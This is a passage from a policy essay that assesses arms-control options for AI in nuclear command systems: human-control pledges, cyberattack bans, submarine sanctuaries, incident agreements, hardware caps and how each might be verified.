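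Such limits would address false alarms and "function creep", which a pledge about the launch decision would not cover. Some are easy to define, such as a rule that software may not send a launch order. Limits on advice are harder to define, because a program that ranks three options by expected casualties could influence a president as much as one that recommends an option outright.

Verification is the main weakness of these proposals. Inspectors in past treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 treaty banned only one of them. A neutron detector could tell them apart. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do in a crisis, and methods for examining its inner workings are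 not yet good enough to settle a dispute. Inspectors might see the key that an officer has to turn before a launch, but they could not easily rule out a hidden circuit that bypassed it.

### A ban on cyberattacks against NC3

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that the major powers agree not to break into each other's nuclear command systems. An agreement today could also bar them from planting false data in the training material for each other's warning software. It would reduce the danger that a government finds an intruder in its nuclear command systems during a crisis and concludes that an attack is about to begin.

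The victim of an intrusion would have to detect it, identify the culprit and work out the intent. The last step may be the hardest, because spying and sabotage begin the same way. Access that lets a spy read messages may also let a saboteur delete them. Much of the fear would therefore remain if only sabotage were banned, but a ban on all access would deprive governments of valuable intelligence, including evidence that an opponent is not preparing to attack.

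Shared networks add another difficulty. The Pentagon plans to connect the sensors and commanders of all its armed services, and it aims to include nuclear command. If China promised to leave US nuclear command systems alone, it might have to spare much of the network that the United States would use in a conventional war over Taiwan, which China is very unlikely to accept. A short list of protected systems that mainly serve nuclear warning, such as certain satellites and large radars, would be more realistic. Opponents already know where most of these are, so listing them would reveal little.

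### Sanctuaries for submarines

During the Cold War, Soviet negotiators proposed zones in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. Geist and Lohn's idea of keeping missiles away from mobile launchers is similar, but for land. Both would protect a country's ability to launch a second strike by restricting where the attacker's forces may go, whatever software they carry.

A circular sanctuary of one million square kilometres would have a radius of about 560 kilometres. A ship moving at 20 kilometres an hour would need 28 hours to reach the centre from the edge, which would give the defender about a day to notice a hostile fleet and move its submarines. Submarines and underwater drones might enter undetected. Even if Russia detected one, it might not want to publish the sonar recording as proof, because the recording would show how well its sensors work. A sanctuary would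 also show an attacker roughly where to look for the defender's submarines.

The exchange would also favor Russia and China, whose submarines often stay close to home. US submarines hardly need a sanctuary, so the United States would give up a wartime advantage and gain little at sea. It would probably want something else in return, such as a lower cap on Russian warheads or a cap on Chinese ones.

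A ban on tracking mobile launchers from space would be self-defeating, because the same satellites that might track launchers for an attack would also be needed to verify a cap. A treaty cannot sensibly protect national technical means while forbidding each side to photograph the other's launchers.

### Notices and an incidents agreement

Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement required US and Soviet ships to keep clear of each other and not to stage mock attacks, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review what had gone wrong. The new version would give governments a forum to share information about military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing US-Chinese talks about incidents at sea.

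The danger is that one government mistakes an accident for a deliberate act. If an uncrewed US vessel rammed a Chinese warship, leaders in Beijing would have to guess whether a commander had ordered the collision or the vessel's software had failed. A US explanation alone would prove nothing, but it would be more believable if the United States had announced in advance that it was operating such vessels in the area, and if officers on both sides had handled earlier accidents together.

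This proposal is probably the easiest of the six to agree on. An encounter with an unannounced vessel would reveal a breach, and the September channel on AI safety could carry some of the notices between Washington and Beijing. But navies would be unlikely to announce the drones that most directly affect a country's second strike, those that follow missile submarines. An incidents agreement could help contain a crisis, but it would not make any launcher or submarine harder to find.

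### Limits on hardware in place of software

Software has no counting rule, so both the Quincy Institute and Morić and Korda look to limit weapons and other systems that the old caps did not cover. As with the 100 interceptors in the earlier example, a cap on conventional missiles would limit what an attacker could do with them even if its software improved.

Of the six proposals, this one offers the best combination of protection and verification, at least for interceptors in space. It also requires the largest concessions from governments. The United States would have to give up much of Golden Dome or some of the missiles it wants for a war in the Pacific, and China would have to restrict missiles that are central to its regional strategy. The pledge of human control would require few concessions but is almost impossible to verify.

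### Whether AI belongs in the same negotiations

The main argument for linking AI to nuclear limits is that better tracking could make nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack, upsetting the balance between countries even if they all kept to a cap. Supporters can cite 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on offensive missiles on the same day as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both had accepted that capping missiles made little sense if either could build unlimited interceptors. There is also a bargaining reason to link the two issues, because a country worried about AI has the most leverage before it accepts a cap.

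Critics reply that negotiators have often succeeded by leaving out what they could not check. Daley recalls that the 1963 test ban excluded underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspections. The treaty still stopped its parties from testing in the atmosphere. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to make a deal on intermediate-range missiles without limits on missile defence, and the summit failed. He dropped the condition in February 1987 and signed a treaty on those missiles in December.

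Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement on AI could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it is unverifiable. A nuclear treaty with an AI clause would have the same weakness. A senator could ask whether the State Department was sure that no Russian command post used a forbidden program, and the department could not truthfully say yes. Opponents would need only 34 Senate votes to block the treaty, and some of them might demand an AI clause to make it easier to defeat.

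These precedents conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases negotiators limited what they could verify. In 1972 they linked limits on missiles to limits on interceptors and their radars, which satellites could count. In 1963 they left out underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. For AI, this suggests including interceptors and perhaps some sensors in the nuclear talks and dealing with software elsewhere.

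Delay is also risky, because the United States and Russia could together upload about 2,640 stored warheads, on the estimates given earlier. If arguments over AI held up a cap for three years, the two countries could deploy many of those warheads. AI is unlikely to make mobile launchers or submarines easy to find in that time. A cap that lasts a few years and leaves out AI therefore looks better than waiting for a fuller agreement.

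The supporters have a stronger case against a 15-year treaty. Negotiators could address it by requiring a review every five years, or by letting countries raise new tracking systems in the treaty's commission, as New START did for new kinds of weapons. A country whose forces had become much easier to find could then ask for a higher cap before deciding to withdraw.

### One treaty, parallel talks or a declaration

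A single treaty would let governments trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The United States could, for instance, offer restraint near Russian submarines in return for fewer Russian nuclear weapons. But a single treaty would also be the slowest option, and a dispute over any part could delay the rest.

Parallel talks keep the subjects apart but allow some trading between them. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva with separate groups for long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. The intermediate-range treaty came first, in 1987, and START I followed in 1991, but the defence and space group never produced a treaty. A country that cares most about AI runs a similar risk, because the other side may lose interest in the AI talks once it has the nuclear cap it wants. To reduce that risk, the country could agree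 to a short-term cap and make its renewal depend on progress in the AI talks.

Much of the expert advice favours small steps. The Federation of American Scientists' specialists doubted that governments could create one comprehensive institution for AI, and preferred voluntary commitments, shared definitions and regular meetings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* likewise suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments could start by being open about their research. The three leaders may already have a starting point in working-level coordination between their countries. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the Shenzhen summit that this would continue, The Korea Times reported.

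A political declaration would be the quickest option, because it needs no Senate vote and no inspections. But a new president could drop it on their first day in office. The United States told the UN committee in November 2025 that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed Russia and China for refusing serious arms control. Another declaration would not change that, though Russia would be endorsing a joint text about human control for the first time.

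### What an uncheckable promise is worth

Governments have made such promises before. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Nobody could verify compliance, because the targets were a computer setting that crews could change back within minutes. If both sides kept the promise, a missile launched by accident would probably fall into the ocean instead of on a city, but neither country could safely reduce its forces on the strength of that promise.

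The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, is the main warning for these proposals. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders believed secret weapons would give them an advantage over countries that complied.

Automatic launch is different because a false alarm could destroy the country that built the system along with its enemy. A government that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has good reason to keep a promise of human control, even if nobody is checking. Horowitz's argument implies that the promise is weakest for a government that fears it could not retaliate. Governments have less incentive to honor a ban on cyberattacks or a submarine sanctuary, since secretly breaking either one could give them an advantage in a war.

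Leaks provide a little enforcement. If a secret breach had a 5% chance of coming out each year, the chance over ten years would be about 40%. That might deter a government that cares about its reputation, but no military planner would rely on it to protect a country's second-strike capability. A US breach would also be more likely to come out than a Russian or Chinese one, because private companies build most advanced American AI and the US press is free to report on it.

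A promise can also influence the government that makes it, because officials who buy warning software can write the rule into contracts and officers can cite it when someone proposes to remove a human check. The UN resolution also asked nuclear-armed states to voluntarily tell other countries how they put human control into practice. The United States, Russia and China could each say, for example, how many people must confirm an alarm before it reaches the president and whether they rely on more than one kind of sensor. Nobody could fully verify the answers, but over the years rivals could compare them with evidence from exercises, leaks and intelligence.
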